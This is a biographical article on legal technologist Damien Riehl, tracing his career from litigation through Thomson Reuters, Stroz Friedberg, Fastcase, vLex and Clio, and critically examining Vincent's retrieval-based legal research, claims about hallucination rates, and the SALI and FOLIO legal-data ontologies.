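# Damien Riehl: from litigator to legal technologist at Fastcase, vLex and Clio

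## Law school, litigation and cybersecurity, to 2019

Damien Riehl is a Minnesota lawyer and programmer who builds software for legal work. He is Solutions Champion at Clio, which sells software for running law firms and for legal research, according to the *About* page on his website. The podcast publisher Legal Talk Network also listed him at Clio in 2026. Before he built software full time, he worked for judges and law firms for about 13 years. The first system he helped design followed the steps of a lawsuit.

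An American civil case follows a fairly fixed order. The plaintiff files a complaint, which sets out the facts and the legal claims, and the defendant files an answer. Lawyers call these papers pleadings. Either side can then file motions, which are requests for a ruling. In a motion to dismiss, for example, the defendant often argues that the complaint describes no legal wrong even if every fact in it is true. The parties then go through discovery, in which they hand over documents and question witnesses under oath. If they don't settle, the case goes to trial. The court keeps a docket, a running record of everything filed and decided in the case.

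Commercial litigators take business disputes through this process. A judicial clerk works for the judge, researching cases and drafting opinions that the judge revises and signs. Litigators and clerks both depend on citators, tools that show whether later decisions have upheld, questioned or overruled a case, because an overruled case can't support an argument.

### Education and clerkships

Riehl says he began programming in 1985. He attended St. John's University in 1994–95 and earned his first degree, a bachelor's in music education, at North Dakota State University. He then worked as a case administrator at the federal bankruptcy court in North Dakota, where he says he managed a third of the state's bankruptcy filings, built the court's first website and filled its database of historical filings. His website places the degree and the court job before law school but gives no dates for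 either.

Riehl graduated in 2002 from William Mitchell College of Law in Saint Paul, where he was executive editor of the law review. In a 2001 student note, listed in *Books + Articles* on his website, he asked whether Napster, Gnutella and Freenet would create "a Copyright Nirvana or Gehenna". All three let people copy files from one another's computers. Napster kept a central index, which gave record companies a single target to sue, while Gnutella and Freenet had no central index.

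Legal research was slow at the time. In *Best of Pioneers and Pathfinders*, a podcast interview by the law firm Seyfarth, Riehl recalled librarians who insisted that students learn to research in books because not everyone could afford Westlaw or Lexis, the two main commercial databases. He remembers that downloading one opinion cost $20. He also used a printed citator to check whether each case was still good law. He thinks none of this made him a better lawyer and that it only delayed the real work.

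After graduating, Riehl clerked for Edward Toussaint, chief judge of the Minnesota Court of Appeals. He drafted opinions and bench memoranda, which brief the judges on a case, and led the editing of the court's style manual. He then worked at the firm Jardine, Logan & O'Brien, where he represented towns and insurers and defended car-accident claims. He next clerked for Michael J. Davis, a judge on the federal district (trial) court in Minnesota, and drafted orders and memoranda in civil and criminal cases, many involving electronic evidence.

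Practice Source's *Law Droid Interview*, a summary of a later interview, says Riehl wrote 52 judicial opinions a year during "federal clerkships". Riehl's CV lists only one federal clerkship and mentions opinions only under the state appeals court. An opinion a week is a believable load for an appellate clerk, so the figure probably refers to his job with Toussaint.

### Robins Kaplan

Riehl next joined Robins Kaplan, a Minneapolis litigation firm, where he worked on patent, copyright, trademark, contract, antitrust and financial disputes. He also wrote the firm's policies on data privacy, security and ethics. Law360, a legal news service that tracks court cases, links his name to two lawsuits on its page *Damien Riehl (Minneapolis, MN)*.

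The larger case is the liquidation of Bernard Madoff's investment firm, for which Law360 lists a New York federal docket dated April 2012. Madoff had paid earlier investors with later investors' money until the scheme collapsed in December 2008. A court-appointed trustee then gathered what was left and sued investors who had withdrawn more than they put in, to repay those who had lost money. Riehl told Seyfarth that he represented victims of Madoff. These could be investors claiming a share of the recovered money or investors the trustee was suing, and the Law360 listing does not show which.

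*Klein v. Bain Capital Partners*, an antitrust class action in Massachusetts, dates from December 2007. Former shareholders of companies bought out by private equity firms accused the firms of agreeing not to outbid one another, which would have held down what the shareholders were paid. The listing also links Riehl and Robins Kaplan to this case but, again, doesn't show what he drafted or argued.

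Riehl is the only source for a third dispute. He told Seyfarth that he was suing JPMorgan over the mortgage-backed securities crisis, but did not name the case. These securities are bonds that pay out from large pools of home loans, and after 2008 many investors sued the banks that had sold them, arguing that the banks had misdescribed the loans. The Practice Source summary also mentions "tobacco litigation", which is harder to identify. Robins Kaplan's famous tobacco case, for the State of Minnesota, settled in 1998, four years before Riehl became a lawyer. The phrase may describe the past work of the litigators he joined.

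Accounts of how long he practised also differ. Riehl told Seyfarth that he had litigated for 15 years, and a 2026 keynote placed all 15 years at Robins Kaplan. *Lawyer*, on his website, lists about 15 years of practice in total, including a decade at the firm. Practice Source lists nine years there, and the speaker biography in ABA TECHSHOW's *Damien Riehl* mentions "over a decade" of complex litigation.

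The keynote's figure for Riehl's time at Robins Kaplan is too high to fit the dates. He graduated in 2002 and left practice in 2015, and those 13 years also include two clerkships and the job at Jardine. Nine or ten years at the firm, starting around 2005 or 2006, would fit. The larger number probably came from a biography like Minnestar's *Damien Riehl*, written a few years after he left the firm, which counts 15 years "working for judges and firms" together. Even that total is slightly high unless it includes his student jobs. The CV calls Davis chief judge, a position he took only in 2008, so Riehl most likely clerked for him before the promotion and uses the later title, as lawyers' biographies often do.

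While litigating, Riehl taught copyright and trademark law at William Mitchell and kept writing about digital property. In a 2014 article, he and Jumi Kassim asked whether people who "buy" digital content are only renting it for life. In another article that year, he, Christina Kunz and two other co-authors wrote about the laws that stop executors and other fiduciaries from managing a person's digital property.

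### Thomson Reuters and the matter plan

In 2015 Riehl left the firm for Thomson Reuters, the publisher of Westlaw. He had just read *Tomorrow's Lawyers* by Richard Susskind, a British writer who argues that legal work can be split into tasks, many of which do not need a traditional lawyer. Riehl told Seyfarth that he had had an idea for legal software throughout ten years of practice. Computers were already good at searching words, and he expected them to get better at it and probably to start synthesizing words too. He thought leaving was risky but staying was riskier, so he took the idea to Thomson Reuters and told the company to build it and hire him.

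This recollection comes from an interview that first appeared in Seyfarth's *Pioneers and Pathfinders* (2023) late that year, about a year after ChatGPT's release. Hindsight may have made the forecast about machines that write seem clearer than it was at the time. The part about the product is better supported, because a patent application followed within about a year and a half.

Riehl would not tell Seyfarth what he had built, citing non-disclosure agreements. The nearest public description is US patent 11,868,936 B2. Justia's *Patents by Inventor Mike Dahn* shows that Thomson Reuters applied for it on 23 May 2017, claiming the date of a provisional application made a year earlier, and received it on 9 January 2024. Riehl is one of its nine inventors. His website credits him with the underlying data structure, a map of every legal task over the life of a matter, but the patent listing does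 not show what each inventor contributed.

The accompanying description, *Systems and Methods for Workflow and Practice Management* (2017), starts from the observation that professional projects repeat. Patent lawsuits, for example, resemble one another, so a firm can save the structure of the work as a template and reuse it. The template for a lawsuit contains templates for its phases, which in turn contain templates for single tasks. A task template can hold guidance, model documents, notes, a cost forecast and the actual cost.

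Patent litigation is the description's main example, and it runs roughly as follows.

1. A lawyer who is planning a suit picks the litigation framework (the others are transactions and advice) and, within it, patent litigation. The software loads a "matter plan" with phases for pre-suit investigation, pleadings, fact discovery, expert discovery, claim construction (deciding what the patent's words cover), motions, settlement, trial and appeal.
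2. Each phase opens into tasks. Before the suit these are pitching to the client, reviewing the patents, estimating damages, choosing a court and forming a first strategy.
3. The software compares the plan with the firm's earlier cases. If the firm hired a local jury consultant halfway through its last case in the same district, the software suggests adding that task from the start and supplies the consultant's contact details and rates.
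4. For the budget, it finds past matters with a similar client, type of case or staffing and reports low, middle and high values (the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles) for measures such as cost, duration and hours.
5. When the lawyer drafts the complaint and reaches the section on jurisdiction, which explains why this court may hear the case, a panel shows the same section from earlier complaints.
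6. The lawyer records the time spent, and that record feeds the estimates for the next case.

The plan uses a "factual matrix" throughout, which lists the facts the client must prove and marks each as known, a best guess or unknown. Each fact can have a task attached. As facts come in, the software can propose new tasks or flag planned ones that no longer matter.

Most of this does not require software that understands law. When the software builds a plan from a questionnaire, it asks yes/no and multiple-choice questions and applies fixed rules to the answers. The skill lies in writing the breakdown, which takes someone who knows the work, and in lawyers recording their time honestly and under the right task. A firm with few similar past cases would get the checklist but not much of a forecast. The patent's description covers what a system could do. It does not prove that Thomson Reuters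 sold all of it, and the company's legal rights depend on the patent's separate, narrower claims.

### Stroz Friedberg and Cambridge Analytica

Riehl next worked at Stroz Friedberg, a cybersecurity firm then owned by the insurance broker Aon. As a vice president, he managed responses to security breaches and digital forensics work, which involves copying and examining electronic data so that it can be used as evidence. He also built electronic discovery tools that grouped similar documents so that reviewers did not have to go through them one by one.

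Riehl was already interested in forensics in 2012, when, still at Robins Kaplan, he and the computer scientist Josiah Dykstra published a law-review article on collecting evidence from "infrastructure-as-a-service" cloud computing, in which customers rent virtual machines in a provider's data centre. An investigator can remove the disk from an ordinary office computer and copy it. A cloud provider's disk may hold other customers' data and may be in another country, so the investigator needs the provider's cooperation and has to show a court that the copy is complete.

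Riehl's best-known assignment at the firm also concerned data held by third parties. In 2013 Aleksandr Kogan, a University of Cambridge academic, released a Facebook app that collected data from the people who installed it and from their Facebook friends. *Attorney General v. Facebook, Inc* (Massachusetts Superior Court, 2020) puts the number of people affected at about 87 million. Kogan sold some or all of the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political advertising firm. Facebook learned of this in December 2015, demanded that the data be deleted and accepted certificates that it had been. In March 2018 news reports revealed that the data had not been deleted.

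Facebook's *Pursuing Forensic Audits to Investigate Cambridge Analytica Claims* (2018), posted on the morning of 19 March, California time, announced that the company had hired Stroz Friedberg to audit Cambridge Analytica, which had agreed to give the firm access to its servers. Kogan had also agreed verbally to an audit, while Christopher Wylie, who had likewise certified that he had deleted the data, had so far declined. Less than four hours later, Facebook added that the auditors had reached Cambridge Analytica's London office that evening but had stood down at the request of the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data-protection regulator.

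The regulator wanted to do the search itself. Legal IT Insider's *ICO seeks warrant to access Cambridge Analytica systems* (2018) reported that its head, Elizabeth Denham, had demanded access to records on 7 March and was now seeking a warrant. Damian Collins, chair of the parliamentary committee on digital affairs, objected to the presence of Facebook's auditors, writing in a tweet quoted by Fortune (2018) that such investigations "need to be undertaken by the proper authorities". The regulator's officers had searched the premises by 24 March, according to Fortune's *Cambridge Analytica's London Offices Searched by U.K. Watchdog* (2018).

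The London audit stopped on the day Facebook announced it, which seems odd given Riehl's description of a long assignment. He told Seyfarth that Facebook "hired me and my company to investigate Cambridge Analytica", and that he flew to Silicon Valley every week and worked 16-hour days on Facebook's campus with its data scientists.

Riehl most likely worked on the wider inquiry Facebook began the same month, into every app that had held large amounts of user data before the company tightened access in 2014. The law firm Gibson Dunn designed and directed it with Facebook's lawyers. Staff ran background checks on developers and searched Facebook's usage records for signs that an app had taken more data than it needed. By September 2019 the inquiry had covered millions of apps, and Facebook had suspended tens of thousands of them. Such work would need people on site for months and matches what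 Riehl describes, but his involvement is an inference.

Riehl's own account is the source for what he did himself. Facebook's statement names the firm but none of its staff. Fastcase (2019), the legal publisher that hired him next, confirmed that he had been a vice president at Stroz Friedberg and had led "world-scale investigations", but did not mention Facebook.

All the Music, Riehl's project to generate every possible short melody by computer, began over a beer after one of those days on the campus. By then he was tired of the travel and wanted to return to legal software. He started at Fastcase on 8 July 2019.

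## Fastcase, vLex and Clio: legal research grounded in real cases

Fastcase hired Riehl as managing director of its legal research platform. Ed Walters and Phil Rosenthal had founded the company in 1999 as a cheaper alternative to Westlaw and Lexis, and many lawyers got access through their state bar association. In July 2019 Fastcase said it had more than 900,000 subscribers. It also cited a survey of over 2,100 Clio customers in which Westlaw, Fastcase and LexisNexis each had just over 20% of users. Clio sold mainly to small and midsize firms, so those shares may not apply to large firms.

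Riehl told Seyfarth that he had known Walters for years and trusted him. He also wanted to work only for companies that owned legal data, which he calls "the new oil", and he thought Fastcase could move faster than its larger rivals.

### Bad Law Bot and Docket Alarm

Riehl's job was to strengthen Bad Law Bot, Fastcase's citator, and to add Docket Alarm's analytics to the research platform. Westlaw and Lexis pay editors to read new decisions and mark the earlier cases that those decisions undermine. Bad Law Bot instead searches opinions for citations that judges have marked with phrases such as "overruled by". This is much cheaper, but it can miss a case that a later court rejected in less standard words.

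Docket Alarm, a Fastcase service founded by Michael Sander, collects the documents filed in lawsuits and the dockets, which are mostly lists of short text entries. To learn how often a judge grants motions to dismiss, a lawyer would have to find each motion and the order that decided it across hundreds of cases. In March 2022 Docket Alarm launched "pleading tags", which do this automatically. Fastcase's launch announcement, *The End of "It Depends"* (2021), has the wrong year in its dateline but places the launch at the Legalweek 2022 conference.

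The software identifies each docket entry's document type, motion type and outcome, according to Docket Alarm's *Pleading Tags*. For example, it records "Order granting motion to dismiss" as an order, a motion to dismiss and a grant. The docket already supplies the judge, court, case type and dates, so the entry becomes a row in a table. Dividing the number of motions a judge granted by the number decided gives the judge's grant rate, and the time between the filing dates of the motion and the order shows how long the judge took to rule.

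The language-parsing technology came from Judicata, a company Fastcase bought in 2020. At launch it had produced more than 11 million tags for the federal courts, drawn from a library of over 600 million documents. The service started with about 200 kinds of tag and later had more than 220, according to vLex's help page *Interactive Timeline and Motion Tags*. The tags come from an open standard published by SALI, a nonprofit that Riehl helped to lead. In an August 2022 announcement from Fastcase, Walters named Riehl among the people applying them to Docket Alarm.

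Riehl also shares a patent from this period, US 12,153,886, "Devices, systems, and methods for displaying and linking legal content". Trea's *Fastcase, Inc*, a listing of the company's patents, dates the published application to 23 November 2023 and the patent to 26 November 2024. Patent Leaderboard, a site that ranks inventors, lists Sander and Judicata's Itai Gurari as the other inventors. The patent probably covers pleading tags or the timeline built on them. All three men worked on that product, and US applications normally become public 18 months after the first filing, which would put the filing around May 2022, two months after the launch. But the title would also fit a tool that links citations to cases.

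Riehl still uses these statistics to show what lawyers can't do on their own. In a June 2026 keynote, replayed by the State Bar of Texas Podcast (2026), he imagined a client asking about the odds of winning a motion for summary judgment, which asks the judge to decide a case without a trial. In his example, most lawyers would answer "pretty good". His figures for the chance of winning were 54% across all courts, 45% in one court, 56% before one judge and about one in three for trademark cases like the client's.

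The last figure sounds the most useful but is probably the least reliable, because each filter leaves fewer cases. If the judge granted four of 12 motions, for example, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 65%. Another of his examples, on how long civil rights cases take to settle in the federal court for Los Angeles, is based on 25 cases. It also treats agreed dismissals as settlements, which is usually but not always right. A client deciding whether to spend $60,000 on a motion should ask how many cases the percentage is based on.

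The federal judiciary charges by the page for most of the records behind such statistics, through a system called PACER. Riehl argues that PACER should be free. In 2025 the courts' administrative office appointed him to an eleven-person group that advises on improving it, according to *Technologist* on his website.

### Two changes of owner

On 4 April 2023 Fastcase (2023) announced that it was merging with vLex, a legal publisher founded in Barcelona. Together they had more than a billion legal documents from over 100 countries. The companies called the deal a merger, but Paul Hastings (2023), the law firm that advised vLex, described it as vLex's acquisition of Fastcase.

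Oakley Capital, a European private equity firm, had bought a majority of vLex the previous September. Oakley and Bain Capital Credit put more money into the combined business but did not disclose the amount, according to LawSites' *In Major Legal Tech Deal, vLex and Fastcase Merge* (2023). Oakley Capital's *vLex combines with Fastcase* (2023) reported that the United States accounted for about 45% of the new group's revenue. The group kept the Fastcase name in the United States, where it reached about 1.1 million lawyers, according to The Star's *Fastcase, vLex merger accelerates investment into legal AI* (2023).

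The merger gave Riehl foreign law to work with and new colleagues. By late 2023 he was a vice president of vLex with the title Solutions Champion, which he described to Seyfarth as "a made up title for a made up job". Each day at 7 a.m. he talked with the chief technology officer in Barcelona and the head of product in London about what to build and how to word the instructions that Vincent, vLex's AI research assistant, sends to its language models. He spent the rest of the day showing the products to lawyers and asking what else they wanted, and took their answers to the next morning's call.

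Riehl is both a designer of Vincent and one of its main promoters. He knows how the product works, but he is also paid to recommend it, so his claims about its accuracy need outside evidence.

Clio completed its purchase of vLex in November 2025 for US$1 billion. According to *Clio Completes Landmark $1B vLex Acquisition*, LegalTechTalk's repost of the company's announcement, Clio raised US$500 million from investors at a valuation of US$5 billion and arranged US$350 million in debt. Oakley received part of its payment in Clio stock, and more than 350 vLex staff joined Clio.

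Riehl kept his title, and his website describes his work at Clio as helping to expand AI products built on the billion-document collection. The larger change is that one company now has both vLex's collection of law and the law firm records in Clio's older software, including matters, hours and bills. The matter plan he had helped design at Thomson Reuters needed both kinds of data, because it forecast the cost of a new case from the firm's past ones.

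### How Vincent answers a question

vLex announced Vincent's generative AI version in 2023, the year a New York lawyer became notorious for filing a brief with cases that ChatGPT had invented. ChatGPT had answered from patterns learned in training, without looking anything up. Vincent uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means fetching relevant documents first and then having a language model answer from them. Riehl compares this to an open-book exam. From his account to Seyfarth, it works like this.

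1. The lawyer types a question, or an argument to support or attack.
2. The software turns the question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It compares this list with the lists for passages from cases, statutes and regulations. Passages on the same point get similar numbers even if they use different words. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.
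3. The search returns the best matches, about 20 cases in Riehl's example. Legal tags can narrow the collection first, for instance to motions to dismiss in one court.
4. A language model receives these texts with the question and drafts a memorandum from them.
5. Next to the answer, Vincent shows the paragraph that supports it, copied from the database, so that the lawyer can check it in seconds.

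The same method can compare the law of several states or countries, or find authority for the other side's argument. Riehl said vLex did not train models on what lawyers typed. By 2026 he was also showing software that takes a complaint and, with no further instructions, lists the claims, the facts behind each, possible defences and questions for the client. He told the Texas audience that this was the work he used to do at Robins Kaplan.

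As an example in the keynote, Riehl gave a language model the statute on how long copyright lasts and asked when Prince's "Purple Rain" would enter the public domain. The model calculated the date from Prince's death in April 2016, the copyright term of the author's life plus 70 years, and the rule that the term runs to the end of the calendar year. The result was 1 January 2087, which Riehl called "the correct legal answer".

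That is correct for the song, assuming Prince wrote it alone and not as someone's employee. *Purple Rain* is also a 1984 film, and a studio film is normally a "work made for hire", meaning the law treats the company as its author. Section 302(c) of the US Copyright Act protects such works for 95 years from publication or 120 years from creation, whichever ends first, so the film would enter the public domain on 1 January 2080, seven years before the song. The 1984 recording has its own copyright, which also expires at the end of 2079 if the recording was made for hire. If Prince and the band were joint authors, that copyright lasts until 70 years after the last of them dies, which could be well after 2087.

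A good copyright lawyer would have asked which "Purple Rain" the client meant. Although the model had the real statute, its answer is wrong for the film.

### Is the risk of hallucination zero?

Riehl's claim about hallucinations has grown stronger over time. In 2023 he told Seyfarth that they were "next to zero" when a model worked from supplied documents. In the 2026 keynote he put the risk at zero for the case text on his screen. He said a database search had found that text, as such searches have done for 40 years, and AI had not written it.

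This is a good argument about the quotations. If the software copies a paragraph from a stored opinion, both the paragraph and the case exist. But the model writes the accompanying memorandum itself, and it can present a dissent as the court's decision or drop a condition from a rule. The search can also return a case from the wrong state or miss the most important one.

The example Riehl was discussing at the time shows the difficulty. He had asked ChatGPT to help programmers who were suing Microsoft and OpenAI over the use of their code. OpenAI argued that the programmers lacked standing, the right to bring a case in federal court, which requires a real injury. ChatGPT produced the argument that the breach of their licence was itself the injury. Riehl wondered whether this was made up, so he put the question to his own tool, which returned real cases that supported the argument.

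Courts have ruled differently in other cases, including *Dinerstein v. Google* (2023), in which the federal appeals court in Chicago held that a breach of contract without actual harm does not give a plaintiff standing. A lawyer arguing there who relied only on the cases Riehl described would probably lose on standing, even though those cases are real.

Riehl told the same audience that, as a judicial clerk, he had read many briefs that cited a real case for something it did not support, and he called that hallucinating too. By that definition, a database can't eliminate the risk. He repeated Walters's advice to read the cases. Elsewhere in the talk, he made the more modest claim that a model given the right documents hallucinates less than people do.

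Independent tests better support the modest version. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), by Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford, tested research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that also used retrieval. It counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or if its source did not support it, and found that the tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. The study did not test Vincent, and language models have improved a great deal since.

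Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues tested Vincent in a randomized trial, *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025). Upper-level law students completed six legal tasks with Vincent, with OpenAI's o1-preview (a reasoning model without a legal database) or with no AI. Vincent raised productivity by roughly 38% to 115% on the tasks where it made a significant difference, and o1-preview raised it by 34% to 140%. Both also improved the quality of the work. The work done with o1-preview contained some hallucinations, while the work done with Vincent contained about as many as the work done without AI.

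This is a good result for Vincent, and probably the best evidence for Riehl's general argument that retrieval works. It doesn't mean there were no such mistakes, since the students without AI made them too. The trial also measured the work students handed in after they had a chance to correct it, so it shows how safe Vincent is when someone checks its output. A client who uses it without a lawyer may not know what to check.

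In his keynote, Riehl cited a blind comparison from September 2023 in which reviewers found more factual errors in human summaries than in machine summaries. Summarizing is the easier part of legal research, because someone has already chosen the document.

### Clio and the fight over case law

In 2026, Clio bought Jurisage, a Canadian legal data company, and then Page, whose software tracks bills and committee hearings across the United States. Mach (2026) reports in *Lawyers often slow to adopt new tech because they 'ask hard questions'* that Clio also announced a document management system, a phone service and an AI assistant that works across its products at its October conference in Boston.

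It has also gone to court over its data. In the keynote, Riehl said that only three companies in the world had the American cases, statutes and regulations that such tools need. That count is too low, because Bloomberg Law also sells cases, statutes and regulations, and free collections such as CourtListener hold millions of opinions. But a complete collection with daily updates is expensive to build, so start-ups have often licensed one.

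One of them was Alexi, an AI company that had licensed data from Fastcase. Fastcase sued Alexi in Washington in November 2025, alleging that it had misused the data to become a direct competitor. In January 2026 Alexi countersued Fastcase and its owner, according to Law360's *Fastcase, Inc. v. Alexi Technologies Inc*.

Another was ROSS Intelligence, which closed its research service in January 2021 after Thomson Reuters sued it for copyright infringement. Ambrogi (2026) describes ROSS's dispute with Clio in *As ROSS Seeks to Come Back from the Dead, Clio Sues*. In 2017 ROSS had paid US$900,000 for Casemaker's case-law database and agreed to pay US$50,000 a year for new decisions. Casemaker merged with Fastcase at the end of 2020, so the contract eventually passed to Clio. In June 2026 ROSS's co-founder Andrew Arruda wrote to Clio that ROSS was restarting and wanted to receive new decisions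 again.

Clio refused, and on 22 October 2026 it asked a federal court in Virginia to rule that it owes ROSS no further updates. The dispute is partly about what a short email exchange from February 2021 meant. A Fastcase vice president asked whether to pause ROSS's invoices, and Arruda replied that things were "on pause for now". ROSS argues that this paused the whole agreement, which has since renewed automatically and runs until 2029. Clio argues that the emails concerned only invoices, that ROSS had already stopped paying in 2020, and that more than five years of silence ended any duty to supply ROSS.

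Clio is not trying to stop ROSS from reopening or to take back the cases ROSS already has. But those cases end in early 2021, so ROSS would have to get newer decisions from someone else. A research tool that used only the older cases could quote every opinion perfectly and still recommend one that a court had since overruled.

Riehl was working at Fastcase when the two sides exchanged those emails, but Ambrogi's account doesn't connect him to the contract or the lawsuit. ROSS says that Arruda reached the understanding in conversations with Fastcase executives, of whom Ambrogi names only Walters.

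## The SALI Alliance and a shared vocabulary for legal data

The labels Docket Alarm uses to tag pleadings come from the SALI (Standards Advancement for the Legal Industry) Alliance, a nonprofit that maintains a legal data standard. Riehl joined as a volunteer, became one of its leaders and, by his own account, greatly expanded the standard. He told Seyfarth that everything SALI makes is free and open source.

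A law firm often keeps its documents, bills and records of its lawyers' experience in separate systems, and may buy each from a different vendor. The same lawsuit might be a "contract dispute" in the document system, "commercial litigation" in the billing system and a "supplier claim" in the client's own records. Software that only compares the words can't match these entries, so if the client asks what its contract cases in New York usually cost, someone has to match them by hand.

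SALI's solution is a common list of legal tags. Each tag is a standard label with a unique identifier and stands for one legal concept. Some tags describe what Riehl calls the substance of law, such as a type of claim, a court, a merger agreement or a force majeure clause, which excuses a party when outside events prevent it from performing. Others describe the business of law, such as whether a client pays a flat fee or by the hour, and whether the hourly bill has a cap.

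### How a tag works

Riehl's standard example is a motion to dismiss a breach-of-contract claim in the Southern District of New York, the federal trial court that covers Manhattan. This takes three tags, one each for the motion, the claim and the court. With 100 kinds of claim, 50 kinds of motion and the 94 federal district courts, a list of separate tags would need 244 entries, while a list of every combination would need 470,000.

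The standard handles synonyms by having software store the identifier, a web address ending in a string of letters and digits, and show users whatever wording they prefer. In California's state courts, for example, the usual equivalent of a motion to dismiss is a demurrer. Riehl said an ordinary keyword search can look for either term and apply the same tag, without a language model.

A federal motion to dismiss and a California demurrer are similar but not identical. A defendant in federal court can use a motion to dismiss to argue that the court has no authority over it, but in California that argument usually requires a motion to quash. A California plaintiff can also file a demurrer against the defendant's answer. Comparing how often judges in the two systems grant "motions to dismiss" would therefore mix somewhat different requests. Pennsylvania's state courts use a third name, preliminary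 objections, though Riehl guessed that there were "maybe two" names for the motion.

SALI's list is also an ontology, which means it names concepts and records how they relate to one another. Someone still has to decide which differences matter, but an ontology could list the demurrer as a separate concept under a broader one for early attacks on a pleading. Users could then count demurrers separately or together with the other early attacks.

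### What does a deposition cost?

Many American law firms already put standard codes on their bills. According to Thomson Reuters' *About UTBMS codes*, the American Bar Association developed the Uniform Task-Based Management System, a set of codes, to classify the services on electronic invoices. As a litigator, Riehl often used L330, the code for depositions, in which lawyers question a witness under oath before trial.

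Riehl told Seyfarth that the code was too broad to show what a deposition costs. The lawyer may be taking the deposition, defending the witness or only observing. The witness may be an expert, an eyewitness or someone chosen to speak for a company, and the lawsuit may be about a patent or a slip and fall. These differences alone give 18 combinations, and Riehl said SALI had tags for every variable. A lawyer who questions an expert in a patent case may need days to learn the technology, while one who observes a witness in a slip-and-fall case may only have to attend, so their average cost would not help a client predict either.

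Riehl slightly overstated the problem when he said the codes had none of these variables. UTBMS's *Litigation Code Set Code Definitions* (2023) gives expert witnesses their own code, L340, defined as "Same as depositions, but for expert witnesses". The type of case is usually available because each invoice belongs to one matter. But L330 covers "All work concerning depositions", from scheduling to the final summary, and doesn't separate taking a deposition from defending one.

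Billing code L210 covers complaints, answers and motions to dismiss together, so a client can't tell from the codes what it paid to fight a motion to dismiss.

SALI has matched the old codes to its own tags so that firms can keep using the codes. Converting a detailed tag to a broad code is easy. For example, taking an ordinary witness's deposition always falls under L330. Converting a broad code to a detailed tag requires more information, which has to come from the lawyer's written description of the work.

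Riehl expected lawyers to groan at the thought of adding all these tags, but he said, "If humans are tagging these things up, you're doing it wrong." A language model can read "took deposition of expert" in a time entry and apply the tags, and he said he knew of many companies already doing this. It should work well when lawyers describe their work clearly. With an entry that reads only "attend deposition", however, the model can't determine who asked the questions without another record.

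The same detail would have improved the cost forecasts in Riehl's matter plan at Thomson Reuters.

### From 1,000 tags to 18,000

Riehl told Seyfarth that SALI had about 1,000 tags when he joined, 10,000 in 2022 and 14,400 the day before their interview in late 2023. A biography on a Stanford Law School conference page from 2024 gives the total as more than 15,000. LexisNexis' *LLMs in legal* puts it above 17,000, and Riehl's website now lists over 18,000.

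These figures probably all come from Riehl. The LexisNexis article has no byline, but it recommends SALI enthusiastically in the first person and compares legal data to oil, as he does. The article also seems to be based on a LexisNexis report that included him as one of nine experts.

A larger vocabulary can describe more kinds of work, but it also gives people and software more chances to choose the wrong tag. Most products need only a small part of the vocabulary. Docket Alarm's pleading tags, for instance, use little more than 1% of its current tags.

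Adoption is a better measure of a standard than size. In 2023 Riehl said that Thomson Reuters, LexisNexis, Bloomberg, the document-management companies iManage and NetDocuments, and some of the world's largest law firms were using SALI's tags. He also said that SALI would soon apply for recognition from ISO, the international standards body. "Using" could mean anything from building a product around the tags to matching a few fields to them. Docket Alarm is the clearest example of adoption, though Riehl worked for its owner.

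By 2025 Riehl was involved with a second ontology, the Federated Open Legal Information Ontology (FOLIO). It comes from the ALEA Institute, whose name stands for the Advancement of Legal and Ethical AI, according to Legaltech News' *Legal Matter Standard Project FOLIO Plans New Features, LLM-Powered Tools* (2025). The institute also releases language models and training data under the name KL3M. *The KL3M Data Project* (2025) describes the data as "copyright-clean" and traceable to the original documents.

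ALEA Institute's *FOLIO* (2024) reports over 18,000 concepts, each with its own identifier, and translations into ten languages. The institute created the project's public code repository in August 2024, and the project's licence lets anyone reuse the ontology with credit. The project's description links to SALI's repository as "prior versions of a related project" and refers readers there for the original contributors. FOLIO probably grew out of SALI's list, which would explain why the two totals are so similar.

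Riehl's website lists him as a member of ALEA's board and says that his FOLIO work helps companies, law firms and software vendors adopt data standards. It uses the past tense for SALI, which it says he led "for years", but the CV on the same site lists SALI's leadership team among his positions, without dates. His connection with ALEA goes back to at least May 2025, when the FutureLaw conference listed him under both vLex and ALEA.

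### Do language models still need tags?

Riehl built most of this vocabulary while language models were becoming able to process legal documents without it. A model can recognize that a demurrer resembles a motion to dismiss, and a search by meaning can find both, so it is reasonable to question whether 18,000 fixed labels are worth maintaining.

Riehl gave Seyfarth two reasons. Tags can narrow a search, as they can in Vincent, so the model receives perhaps 25 relevant motions instead of an enormous collection. They also give different systems a common identifier, which he said language models could not do. The LexisNexis article adds that tags make it possible to calculate figures such as the percentage of a firm's matters that involve a certain issue, and that they improve precision (the share of retrieved documents that are relevant) and recall (the share of relevant documents that are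 retrieved). It calls all of this "impossible for LLMs alone".

Without a shared vocabulary, a language model could still translate one system's labels into another's, or read every matter a firm has handled and count the patent cases. But it would have to reread the matters for each new question, and it might classify a borderline case differently the next time. The sensible solution is to save its answers in a standard form, as tags.

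A common identifier becomes more useful as the number of systems grows. Ten systems that each use their own labels have 45 pairs to translate between, but only ten translations are needed if each system maps its labels to a shared standard. A model can make those translations faster, but everyone still has to agree on the standard.

The argument about narrowing a search is weaker, because a filter excludes relevant documents that are tagged incorrectly. In Riehl's example, the docket supplies the court, but software has to identify the motion and the claim. If the software gets each right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, about 10% of the relevant motions will never reach the model or the lawyer. Using tags to rank results instead of excluding them would avoid some of this loss.

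Hude (2025) notes that older legal AI, which applied explicit rules, gave the same output for the same input and let people trace each decision, but took significant effort to build. Language models remove much of the work of tagging documents, but they are less consistent than fixed rules. A firm can at least inspect a saved tag and correct it. People still have to define the concepts and keep them up to date.

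FOLIO has moved in the direction Riehl recommends. Its developers were planning automated document tagging in August 2025, and Legaltech News' *FOLIO Launches New AI-Powered Tools for Categorizing and Tagging Legal Information* (2026) reported the launch of new tools the following March. ALEA Institute's *FOLIO Python Library* lets a language model match a plain phrase such as "redline lease agreement" to concepts in the ontology. In a March 2026 test of four model set-ups on five queries, the average search took between 1.1 and 3.6 seconds and returned about four concepts. These results suggest that machine tagging is fast, but the published results include no accuracy figures, and five queries would be too few to measure accuracy.

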